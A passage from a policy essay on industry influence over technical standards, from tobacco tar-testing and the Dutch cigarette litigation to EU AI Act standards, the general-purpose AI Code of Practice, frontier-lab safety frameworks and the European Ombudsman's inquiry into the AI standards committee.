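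A 1993 memo by Manuel Bourlas, a Philip Morris manager, describes how Marlboro came to meet the European Community's tar limit of 15 milligrams. The Marlboro sold there had measured about 15.5. Bourlas recalled that the company had known since 1988 that a limit was coming. It put together a team representing 23 national markets to harmonise the different test methods then in use. After three years, this work produced a new ISO method that gave readings about 1 milligram lower for cigarettes of that strength. Marlboro now measured about 14.5, and Bourlas noted that "no product change ever took place".

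This memo comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's three-part test for capture than anything in the car or device cases. The benchmark is a number in a law, and the company had an obvious interest in not changing its best-known cigarette. The memo records deliberate action and its effect on the result. A researcher who had only the old and new versions of the standard would have seen a technical revision with a good public explanation. Countries did use different methods, and according to another Philip Morris memo, results for the same Marlboro could differ by as much as 2 milligrams.

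Even so, the evidence is incomplete. Bourlas may have exaggerated the team's success to impress colleagues, and the memo does not show why the other committee members agreed. Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, objects that Bialous and Yach relied on a few "highly selective quotations" from company memos, including to support their claim that the industry changed the method to suit itself. The objection has some merit, because people who search a huge archive for evidence of influence tend to find the most damaging sentences. The committee's attendance figures are harder to dismiss on these grounds. Of the 52 people at its 1995 plenary meeting, seven identified themselves as representing a national standards body, and two more came from the secretariat.

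The 1-milligram change probably did little harm. If the method had stayed the same, Philip Morris could have met the limit by adding more holes to the filter, and smokers who covered the holes would have inhaled about as much as before. The holes therefore mattered more than the revision. The files show what companies knew about them because two of the companies quarreled.

In the early 1980s British American Tobacco sold Barclay cigarettes as having 1 milligram of tar. Smokers' lips inevitably blocked part of the four air channels in the filter, and with the channels blocked the figure was 5 milligrams. Philip Morris complained that the ISO method was unsuitable for this filter. British American Tobacco replied that every ventilated cigarette delivers more tar to a smoker than the test machine measures, so Barclay deserved no special treatment. The companies took the dispute to ISO meetings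 in Paris, Turkey and China. By 1989 they had agreed that CORESTA would develop a new method for channelled filters that left the readings for ordinary ventilated cigarettes unchanged.

Competition therefore exposed a misleading test only where the test favored one company over another. Neither company gained from correcting an error that made both companies' cigarettes look better. Their admissions show that they knew the original method understated what smokers inhaled and kept it anyway, but don't prove that anyone designed it to mislead.

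The archives also contain higher-level agreements. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, which draws on the companies' own papers, describes a body that the chief executives of seven companies founded in 1977 and 1978, whose members agreed to "hold the line" on what they admitted to governments about smoking and health. That makes a joint strategy on test methods more believable, though it isn't direct evidence of one. The committee now has a wider range of participants, and ISO lists the World Health Organization, the European Commission and an alliance of anti-smoking groups as liaison organisations alongside CORESTA.

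### The Dutch lawsuit

RIVM's 2018 results led to a legal challenge. On 31 July 2018 the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, a hospital, several doctors' associations and others asked the Dutch product safety authority to make sure that cigarettes met the limits when people smoked them as intended, and to take those that failed off the market. The foundation's website reproduces their letter (TabakNee's *HANDHAVINGSVERZOEK inzake SJOEMELSIGARET* (2018)). The authority refused because the EU's tobacco directive prescribes the ISO methods and the cigarettes passed. The foundation took the case to the Rotterdam court, which referred questions to the EU Court of Justice.

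In *Filter cigarettes* (case C-160/20, February 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the directive makes the ISO methods mandatory and is valid. It held that legislators may refer to a private body's standards, even if the EU's Official Journal has not published them. The judges also saw a benefit in having one method, since otherwise each country could use its own test to keep cigarettes out.

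The Dutch court had asked whether the industry's role at ISO breached the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. The Court of Justice held that the treaty does not forbid all participation, so the "mere fact" that companies took part did not make the rule invalid. The ruling leaves open what a court would do with proof that companies had steered the text. Researchers had known about the problem of covered holes for decades, but the judges declined to consider the studies the Dutch court had cited on it, because they all dated from after legislators adopted the directive in April 2014.

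The Court's ruling on secrecy was more helpful to the foundation. The standards bound companies because companies could obtain them from their national standards bodies. But a standard made mandatory by law binds the general public only if it has been published in the Official Journal. If these standards did not bind the foundation, the Dutch court had to look for a method suitable for measuring what a cigarette releases when used as intended, consistent with a high level of health protection.

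The Rotterdam court decided in November 2022 that the ISO method did not bind the foundation and did not comply with the directive, because the method took too little account of covered holes (Rechtbank Rotterdam, *uitspraak van de meervoudige kamer van 4 november 2022*, 2022). The court gave the authority six weeks to start enforcing the limits (DutchNews.nl, *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules*, 2022). The Dutch authorities appealed, as did Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and other companies named in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* (2026).

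The appeal court sent further questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and this time the foundation lost. The Court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) explains that people must have free access to the standards and that the EU must bear the cost, but that someone who has already had access cannot demand another method merely because the Official Journal never published the official one. The foundation had consulted the standards for the case in the library of the Dutch standards body, according to TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026). On 13 October 2026 the Dutch appeal court annulled the Rotterdam judgment in a final ruling (Blik op nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten*).

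Eight years of litigation won the public a right to read the test but did not change the test itself. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the April judgment, saying it clarified access to harmonised standards. The judgment goes further than the Public.Resource.Org ruling by making the EU pay for free access, but the cigarette standards are mandatory and most harmonised standards are not.

The EU institutions can change the method, as the French National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026) points out. The directive lets the Commission adapt the method to scientific progress or to internationally agreed standards. In October 2017 the Dutch health secretary asked for a more realistic method, according to DutchNews.nl's *Calls for new European method to measure cigarette harm* (2017). ISO itself published an intensive method in 2018, but the directive still prescribes the old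 one.

### From cigarettes to CV filters

AI developers have different incentives from cigarette makers. An accurate test would have made every brand of cigarette look worse, so no company had much reason to want one. But a vendor whose CV filter really is less biased gains from a test that can show it, and recruiters who fear discrimination claims may pay more for a filter that scores well. Developers also need good tests because they often don't know in advance how their systems will fail, whereas the makers of ventilated cigarettes knew that smokers' fingers covered the vents.

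The AI Act also gives standards less legal weight than the tobacco directive does. Under the directive, the ISO result determines whether a cigarette complies. The Act's presumption of conformity only shifts the burden of proof, so an authority could use a better test to show that a CV filter breaks the law despite meeting the standard.

But whoever chooses what a test measures has the same power over AI standards. Legislators set a precise limit for tar, and companies could comply with it without reducing what smokers inhaled. Suppose the law allowed CV filters a gap of at most 3 percentage points between the shortlisting rates for men and women, and the standard tested them on complete CVs with no career breaks. A filter might shortlist 30 per cent of the men and 29 per cent of the women in the test, but only 24 per cent of the women among real applicants, because more of them have taken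 time off to raise children. The filter would pass without anyone weakening the legal limit.

How people use the product can matter just as much. If the standard measured bias across a shortlist of 100 but recruiters read only the first ten names, the test could miss a product that ranked nearly all the women in the bottom half. The vendors would probably notice this first, as the cigarette companies did with smokers' fingers. The Barclay dispute suggests that a rival would complain if only one vendor benefited, but perhaps not if they all did.

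The committee's papers would not be enough to prove that vendors had chosen such a test on purpose. Anyone reading the minutes of the ISO meetings would have seen engineers harmonising their test methods, which is respectable work. The reason for it was in a company memo that became public only because American states had sued over the harm from smoking.

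## Rules for the most advanced AI models

The forty-person company may well have built its CV filter on a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The AI Act has separate rules for the providers of these models. Every provider must document its models and have a policy for respecting copyright (Article 53). Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose misuse or failure could harm society as a whole. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

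No harmonised standard covers these duties yet. Most of the large providers follow a voluntary Code of Practice instead.

### Few companies and young methods

Outsiders can test a CV filter with a few thousand CVs, but to test one of the most advanced models properly they need a large computing budget and often a version of the model without its safety filters, which only the provider can supply. Even regulators have had to wait for access, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported in September.

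The methods are also too new for anyone to have settled how to use them. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes a choice OpenAI made when it tested whether its model GPT-6 Astra could carry out dangerous tasks. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse such tasks, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI chose to count each refusal as if the model had completed the task.

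Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 50 and refuses 20. It scores 50 per cent if refusals count as successes, as they do under OpenAI's rule, 30 per cent if they count as failures and about 38 per cent if the tester leaves them out. If the provider's stricter safeguards start at 40 per cent, they apply only under OpenAI's rule. OpenAI took the cautious option and disclosed it, but another company could choose differently, and an outsider comparing the two scores might not notice. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that providers' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

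When so few companies do the testing, "state of the art" can easily come to mean whatever they happen to do.

### How the Code was written

The Commission's AI Office asked independent experts, many of them academics, to draft the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Three chairs and six vice-chairs wrote its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies could lobby the chairs but had no vote on the text, and the public could read every draft. The process was more open than JTC 21's in both respects. The three drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025).

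In their introduction to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs say they collected comments through a survey, working group meetings and workshops for providers. The main complaint was about the workshops. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, reports that nearly 400 organisations took part in the process, but only model providers were invited to these workshops. Fifteen American companies made up almost half of the providers it lists. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the officials should answer. They could not unmute themselves, and could react to other speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and a participant said officials told them only minor changes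 were still possible.

Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. They did outnumber the developers, but a company that can explain its objections to the chairs in a small meeting probably has more influence than a charity whose question ranked eleventh in a poll. The workshops had a good justification, since the chairs needed facts about testing that only a few companies had. But that doesn't explain why, according to the campaigners' sources, participants never received the minutes.

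Consultancies helped the AI Office run the process by organising meetings and summarising comments. The investigation also found that they had commercial ties to Microsoft, Google and other providers. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, and the report does not identify any summary that the consultants slanted.

### What changed between drafts

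The best evidence of industry influence concerns discrimination. The second draft put large-scale illegal discrimination on the list of systemic risks that every signatory must assess. Google and Microsoft each sent governments a paper asking for this assessment to become optional, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they made the request in identical words. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration".

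The final text makes four risks compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other possible systemic risks, and discrimination is among the examples they must consider. Each company then decides whether each of these is systemic for its model. If the maker of the model behind the CV filter decides that discrimination isn't, the forty-person company has to do most of the work of finding the bias.

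This episode comes fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The companies had an interest, acted together and got the change they asked for. It is harder to establish the benchmark for judging that change. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. The chairs could therefore have concluded from the law alone that discrimination did not belong on the compulsory list. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the list includes manipulation, which doesn't require an advanced model either. The public record does not show what persuaded the chairs.

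Independent testing fared better. A non-profit representative told the campaigners that companies had resisted external evaluation, though less fiercely than they had resisted the copyright rules. The March draft called for independent external assessment of systemic risks, including tests of the model. The final text requires outside evaluators to test the model but leaves the rest of the assessment to the company, which is a narrower but still substantial requirement.

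*Coded for Privileged Access* came out before the final text, so it cannot show how much the companies won in the end. In their statement, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but call the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that it would push companies towards safer practice, but Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

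Companies could refuse to sign the Code, a form of leverage they lack in a standards committee. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," a civil society representative told the campaigners. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the Dutch non-profit ALLAI (2025). Companies that refuse do not escape the Code entirely because, according to GovAI, it also informs how the Commission judges whatever alternative a non-signatory proposes.

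### Best practice, state of the art and "appropriate"

The Code's glossary separates two ideas that the standards bodies' definition of state of the art runs together.

| Term | Meaning in the Code | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | The methods that providers of these models accept as the best | One way to meet a duty to do what is "appropriate" |
| State of the art | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | Model evaluations, risk modelling, estimates of risk |
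| Appropriate | Whatever is suitable and necessary for the purpose, which may be best practice, the state of the art or something newer | Risk limits, safety margins, safeguards |

Best practice is therefore defined as what incumbents already do, but state of the art is not. Suppose every provider tests for biological risk with written questions, and a university then shows that a trial with novices in a laboratory reveals much more. Under the definition JTC 21 uses, the trial would probably not count as state of the art until practitioners had accepted it. Under the Code it could count immediately, and a signatory that kept using only written questions would have to defend that choice.

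The requirement for safeguards is looser, since they need only be "appropriate". A recital adds that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk with less advanced ones. How much this tightens the requirement depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets "conclusively".

Each company also sets its own pass mark. It defines measurable levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, adds a safety margin and justifies all of this to the AI Office. Two companies could get the same result on the same test and reach opposite decisions. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several non-profit groups and researchers object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

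The AI Office at least sees those declarations. Signatories must send it their full evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and it can ask for more. JTC 21 has no such right to see vendors' data. The Office can use these reports to learn which company has the best method and then ask the others why they don't use it. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. By November it was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

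The European Commission has begun to look outside the AI industry for benchmarks. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's rules on who in a company is responsible for risk, and relates them to best practice in other safety-critical industries. Those industries can offer guidance on management structures, which banks and airlines also need, but none has an established way to test whether an AI model will evade human control.

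It is still hard to tell whether the Code has changed what companies do. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports OpenAI's account of how its work fits the Code, but a good fit could mean either that OpenAI improved its practices to match the text or that the text already described them. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks with graded risk levels in 2023, before drafting began, so at least the Code's basic structure came from existing practice.

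### Models "similarly safe" to an older one

Appendix 2 of the safety chapter lets a company skip some duties for a new model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference can be a model that has completed the Code's full risk assessment. It can also be any model on the market before 10 July 2025, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

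The new model must then meet three conditions, which the company assesses separately for each risk. First, the company must foresee no materially different way for the model to cause the harm. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Third, no known difference between the models, for example in their safeguards, may make the new one materially riskier.

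Suppose a company released Model A in April 2025 and no outsider ever tested it. Model A scored 40 on a test of cyberattack skills and 35 on a test of dangerous biology.

| New model | Cyber score | Biology score | What else is different | Outside evaluation for these two risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 39 | 34 | Nothing | Not required |
| C | 62 | 34 | Nothing | Required for cyber only |
| D | 39 | 34 | The company removed the filter on requests for malware | Required for cyber only |
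| E | 39 | 34 | Criminals have since used Model A in a serious attack | Probably required for cyber, as Model A may no longer count as safe |

Under the Code, the company's own past practice sets the requirement for Model B. The company must still run its own tests and report to the AI Office, but it needs no outside evaluators before or after the release. If all the identified risks qualify, it can also skip the six-monthly report updates. If Model A was riskier than anyone realised, Model B can pass with the same unrecognised risks.

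Model C shows why the exemption seldom helps a company's flagship, which customers buy because it can do more than the last one. It mainly affects smaller and cheaper models, and exempting those is sensible when few people are qualified to test models. The route for models released before July 2025 is harder to defend, because it treats a model as safe even though no one has assessed it under the Code. If evidence against the old model appears later, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped.

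Small increases could also add up if Model B served as the reference for a successor that scores one point more, and so on. The appendix calls the skipped steps part of the full assessment, which suggests that Model B has not completed it and cannot be a reference, but it does not explicitly rule out using Model B as one.

A second exemption removes the duty to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. The rule makes sense because thieves gain little from stealing a model that is worse than a free one. It also means that one company can end its competitors' duty by releasing a more capable model for anybody to download.

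### From a code to a harmonised standard

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. After that, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity.

Signing the Code does not create a presumption of conformity. Martino Lena writes that it does, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the presumption as unique to harmonised standards, and the Code's safety chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. However, CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission confirmed in an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the Act's requirements, so a signatory that keeps its commitments is fairly safe from being found non-compliant.

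The Commission does not seem to have requested a standard for these models, though Article 40 allows it to (*Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). In November 2025, *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to try out the Code first, which could leave companies without the legal certainty of a standard until at least 2030. In May 2026, the Commission's FAQ still described the standards under development as only for high-risk systems.

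A request would move the drafting from independent chairs to a committee that companies can join, and the public would no longer see the early drafts. Perhaps ten companies have trained a frontier model, so their employees would supply much of the committee's practical knowledge. The chairs hope that their chapter will be a starting point for global standards. If the committee began with the Code's text, anyone who compared the standard with the Code could at least see where it had been weakened.

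On the other hand, the presumption would give companies more reason to accept a strict text, as a larger gain did in the example of the five firms. Meta could refuse the Code and lose little, but it might be more reluctant to give up a presumption that its competitors had.

### American laws without an agreed yardstick

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that build the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law does not set a minimum level for those practices or appoint anyone to decide when the industry has reached a consensus. A developer can therefore comply with a modest framework,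 as long as it follows that framework and makes no misleading claims about the risks.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also makes large developers publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further and will be the first American state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

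Financial auditors measure companies against accounting standards that the companies did not write. No equivalent exists for the safety of advanced models, so the obvious standard for an auditor to use is the developer's own framework. But suppose one company promises that its filters will stop 90 per cent of dangerous requests in a test, and they stop 92 per cent, while another promises 99 per cent and achieves 97. An auditor who checked only whether each company had kept its promise would pass the first and fail the second, although the second is safer, and companies would soon learn to promise less.

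Such an audit would still be useful because it would catch companies that don't do what they publicly claim. To get companies to improve their practices, auditors would need criteria from elsewhere.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could supply these standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its reports cover subjects such as risk thresholds and safety evaluations, and a developer that had to show an "industry-consensus" practice could hardly find a better document to cite. Cigarette companies had a similar arrangement, settling test methods in CORESTA before ISO endorsed them. But the Forum publishes its reports, and its members have better reasons than cigarette makers to want accurate tests. No evidence comparable to the tobacco files suggests that they have used the Forum to weaken a rule.

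Templates written by independent groups also start from what companies do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* in 2025. The draft draws mainly on the EU Code, then on SB 53 and METR's survey of company policies. METR says it does not believe the example is state of the art. The EU Code may be the best available yardstick for American auditors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide.

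The US government has mostly left the writing of standards to industry. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre tests models under voluntary agreements and publishes guidance, and its parent agency prepares early drafts that private standards bodies can take over. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Until the administration releases that information, auditors cannot use the government's tests as a benchmark.

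### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Some companies' frameworks allow them to lower their safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

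Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause in a footnote. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another company reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, but would then publicly acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. The OpenAI and Anthropic texts were still in force in November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared company frameworks with the Code's measures. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

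The argument for these clauses is that safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use an equally capable model without them. The careful company would lose customers without preventing many attacks. This can be correct for one company at a given moment. But if the competitor repairs its filters three months later, criminals can switch to the company that relaxed its safeguards, and a third company may already have relaxed its own in response.

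The EU Code has no general exception of this kind. A signatory may release a model only if it finds the risks "stemming from the model" acceptable, whatever its competitors do. But signatories write their own criteria, so a company could try to count only the risk its model adds to what is already available. The AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that reasoning. If it did, the least careful company could weaken everyone's safeguards just by releasing a model, without the veto it needed in the example of the five firms.

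## Safeguards inside the committee

In JTC 21, unlike in the drafting of the Code of Practice, company employees can write clauses and help decide the votes. Several safeguards are meant to stop them from dominating the result: the EU pays other groups to take part, some of those groups lead parts of the work, and only national bodies may vote. No rule requires participants to tell the public who employs them, and a complaint about this reached the European Ombudsman in 2025.

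### Seats and grants for four organisations

The EU funds four stakeholder organisations to speak for people who do not attend standards meetings, such as rejected job applicants. They are Small Business Standards, the consumer body ANEC, the environmental coalition ECOS and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

CEN's *2025 Report to the European Commission* sets out the rights of ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and Small Business Standards. They can propose new standards, comment on drafts, take part in working groups and observe the committees above them, but they cannot vote. Since 2017, ANEC, ECOS and ETUC have been able to submit a formal Opinion on a draft, once during the enquiry and again at the voting stage. Small Business Standards gained the same right in September 2024. The committee has committed to considering each Opinion and replying to it, particularly if it is unfavourable. A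 draft still passes if enough national bodies approve it, even if all four organisations oppose it.

CEN received 57 Opinions in 2025: 38 favourable, 15 unfavourable and four abstentions. The organisations are evidently willing to object, but these totals don't show whether any objection changed a standard. The fast track for AI standards also weakens the right to give Opinions. If CEN and CENELEC publish a draft without a formal vote, the organisations lose their second Opinion, and the committee doesn't address the first until the next version.

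The grants are small for the number of groups each organisation could take part in. The table divides each organisation's average yearly grant, as the European Commission reported it to the Ombudsman, by the number of CEN groups open to that organisation in 2025. The grants cover all standardisation, not just AI.

| Organisation | Average yearly EU grant | CEN groups | Grant per group |
|---|---|---|---|
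| Small Business Standards | €1,650,000 | 212 | about €7,800 |
| ANEC | €1,370,000 | 215 | about €6,400 |
| ECOS | €833,000 | 236 | about €3,500 |
| ETUC | €366,000 | 58 | about €6,300 |

At €50 an hour, ANEC's €6,400 would pay for 128 hours a year, less than half of the 300 hours that one JTC 21 expert spent on a single working group. The actual number of hours is lower, because the grants also pay for policy work, publicity and committees outside CEN. The organisations can, however, concentrate on a few subjects. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, according to the Commission, while ECOS seems only to monitor the work.

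The Commission reports that its funding for the organisations grew between 2015 and 2023 and that they took part in more technical discussions over time, so the grants do help them attend. It also acknowledges that they still struggle with the length and cost of the process, a lack of skills in standardisation, and weak participation at national level. Weak national participation matters most for the outcome, because the votes are cast at that level.

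### Who may vote

CEN's 34 members are national standards bodies, one for each country, so a company cannot vote on an AI standard in its own name. The votes of larger countries carry more weight. At ETSI, the third European standards body, which deals mainly with telecommunications, companies are members and can vote directly.

Legislators responded to the ETSI system with Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, which has applied since July 2023. Under the regulation, only national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a Commission request for harmonised standards, whether to start the projects needed to fulfil it, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. CEN and CENELEC already left these decisions to national bodies, so the regulation changed less for them than for ETSI.

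The regulation affected members from outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. CEN's members include the British, Swiss, Turkish, Serbian and North Macedonian bodies, which the regulation does not recognise as national standards bodies. CEN therefore counts votes on the Commission's requests twice, once with all members and once with EEA members only, and a proposal must pass both counts. Ignoring the weights, a proposal supported by 14 of the 29 EEA bodies and all five of the others would pass the full count with 19 of 34 votes but fail the EEA count.

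According to CEN, every request put to a vote under the new rule has passed both counts, so the second count has not yet changed an outcome. CEN accepted 13 requests in 2025, including the revised one for AI, and refused none. The rule could still change the result of a close vote on a finished standard.

The regulation protects national control of the vote but does not limit who influences a country's position. If a company's employees persuade the mirror committees in Ireland, France and the Netherlands, the company has the support of three countries in both counts. A consumer group would need members on those committees, where civil society has very few seats.

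ANEC has tried to fill that gap. In February 2025 it set up a nine-person AI taskforce to prepare members to join their national mirror committees, according to ETUC's June 2025 newsletter. This is the right goal because a mirror committee, unlike an Opinion, can change a vote. But the taskforce's members come from only eight of CEN's 34 countries, and ANEC needed money from a private fund, the European AI & Society Fund, to launch it.

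### The inclusiveness group and the convenors

JTC 21 has had a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, when Small Business Standards and ETUC proposed one. An ETUC representative chairs it, and ANEC recently supplied a co-chair. Civil society organisations, a few industry representatives and Commission officials attend its monthly meetings.

The group mainly addresses a lack of information. Its newsletter, which goes to about 500 people, lists the existing drafts and when the enquiries will open. In April 2025 it also helped run an online workshop where the project editors for risk management explained their draft's structure to invited civil society groups from several countries. This let people outside the committee respond while the text could still change, months before any public enquiry.

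The group has no say over the text, however, and it works under the same confidentiality rules as everyone else. The newsletter directs readers who want details of a draft to their national standards body. After its survey of JTC 21's members, the group proposed measures to make the committee more inclusive. The Commission told the Ombudsman that these proposals are on the committee's password-protected platform, so people outside the committee cannot read them.

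Non-industry bodies also lead some of the work, but less than the Commission's list suggests. The list's main example is Small Business Standards, which convenes the working group on risk and quality management and can make sure that small organisations are heard there. But Small Business Standards represents companies, some of which sell AI. A small vendor of CV filters may want a cheaper bias test as much as a large vendor does, so the convenor's post protects small firms from large ones more than it protects job applicants from vendors. ETUC heads the inclusiveness group, but that post gives it no control over any standard.

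### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts writing the AI standards in JTC 21, and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that Small Business Standards convenes. The Commission replied in August that its department responsible for AI did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

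By then the campaigners had turned to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. In a complaint of 16 July 2025 they argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and that the Commission should therefore introduce rules like those for its own expert groups, which advise it on new policies and laws. They made four demands:

- publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards;
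- make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent;
- publish the minutes and working documents of committees and working groups;
- improve the balance of interests represented.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In the opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission 13 questions. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. She challenged that statement, which she found hard to reconcile with recent court rulings.

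In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the results, but rejected the expert-group rules as unsuitable. It said that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 had the same rule, the Commission argued, companies that provide AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose "much needed technical industry expertise".

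Anjinho was not satisfied on transparency. In April she asked for her staff to meet the Commission's, for reasons given in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had argued that the Public.Resource.Org ruling does not cover minutes and drafts, but she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. She also wanted to know whether the Commission had any legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

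The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews standards meaningfully before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. But she stressed that procedures for designing such measures should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so. Two days later, her office announced the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

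The decision does not settle whether JTC 21 is balanced, because the Ombudsman can judge only EU institutions, and CEN and CENELEC are private associations. Her suggestions are not binding, although EU institutions usually follow them. Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026) reports that institutions follow 78 per cent of her suggestions and 89 per cent of her formal proposals. In this case, even if the Commission were willing, it would need CEN and CENELEC to cooperate.

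### Disclosing an interest and excluding its holder

None of the campaigners' four demands would remove a company from the committee, so the Commission's argument about expertise does not address what they specifically asked for. For example, if the committee published the name of a vendor of CV filters, the vendor's engineer would still know just as much about the product.

The expert-group rules are also milder than the Commission implied in its reply. Under its 2016 decision on these groups, the conflict-of-interest rules apply to people it appoints in a personal capacity to act in the public interest. Companies and trade associations can join as organisations and speak for their own interests, as long as they are on the EU's public register of lobbyists. The Commission could apply the same distinction to JTC 21. Company employees would take part openly as such, and only people who claimed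 to be independent would have to show that they were.

A committee can also combine disclosure with limits on what a person does, such as letting a vendor's engineer give evidence but not edit the clause that the vendor's product must pass. On American drug committees, nearly all the members who declared financial ties still took part, which shows that disclosure and participation are compatible.

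Disclosure could drive some experts away. A consultant whose client insists on secrecy might leave, and an employer might stop sending people if journalists began to call them. If AI expertise is as scarce as the Commission believes, losing even a few experts could delay a standard. But the Commission offered no evidence on how many would leave, and the risk of losing some experts is a much weaker argument against disclosure than the claim that a rule would bar them all.

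Publishing names would also have limited effect. The drug committee members with ties still voted for the product slightly more often than their colleagues did, even though everyone knew about the ties. In JTC 21, publishing names would mainly help the convenor judge consensus. If seven experts from seven countries support a weaker clause and the list shows that they share an employer, the convenor can count their support as one company's opinion. Researchers could also use the list to settle whether business has a majority.

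### Privacy, copyright and sales

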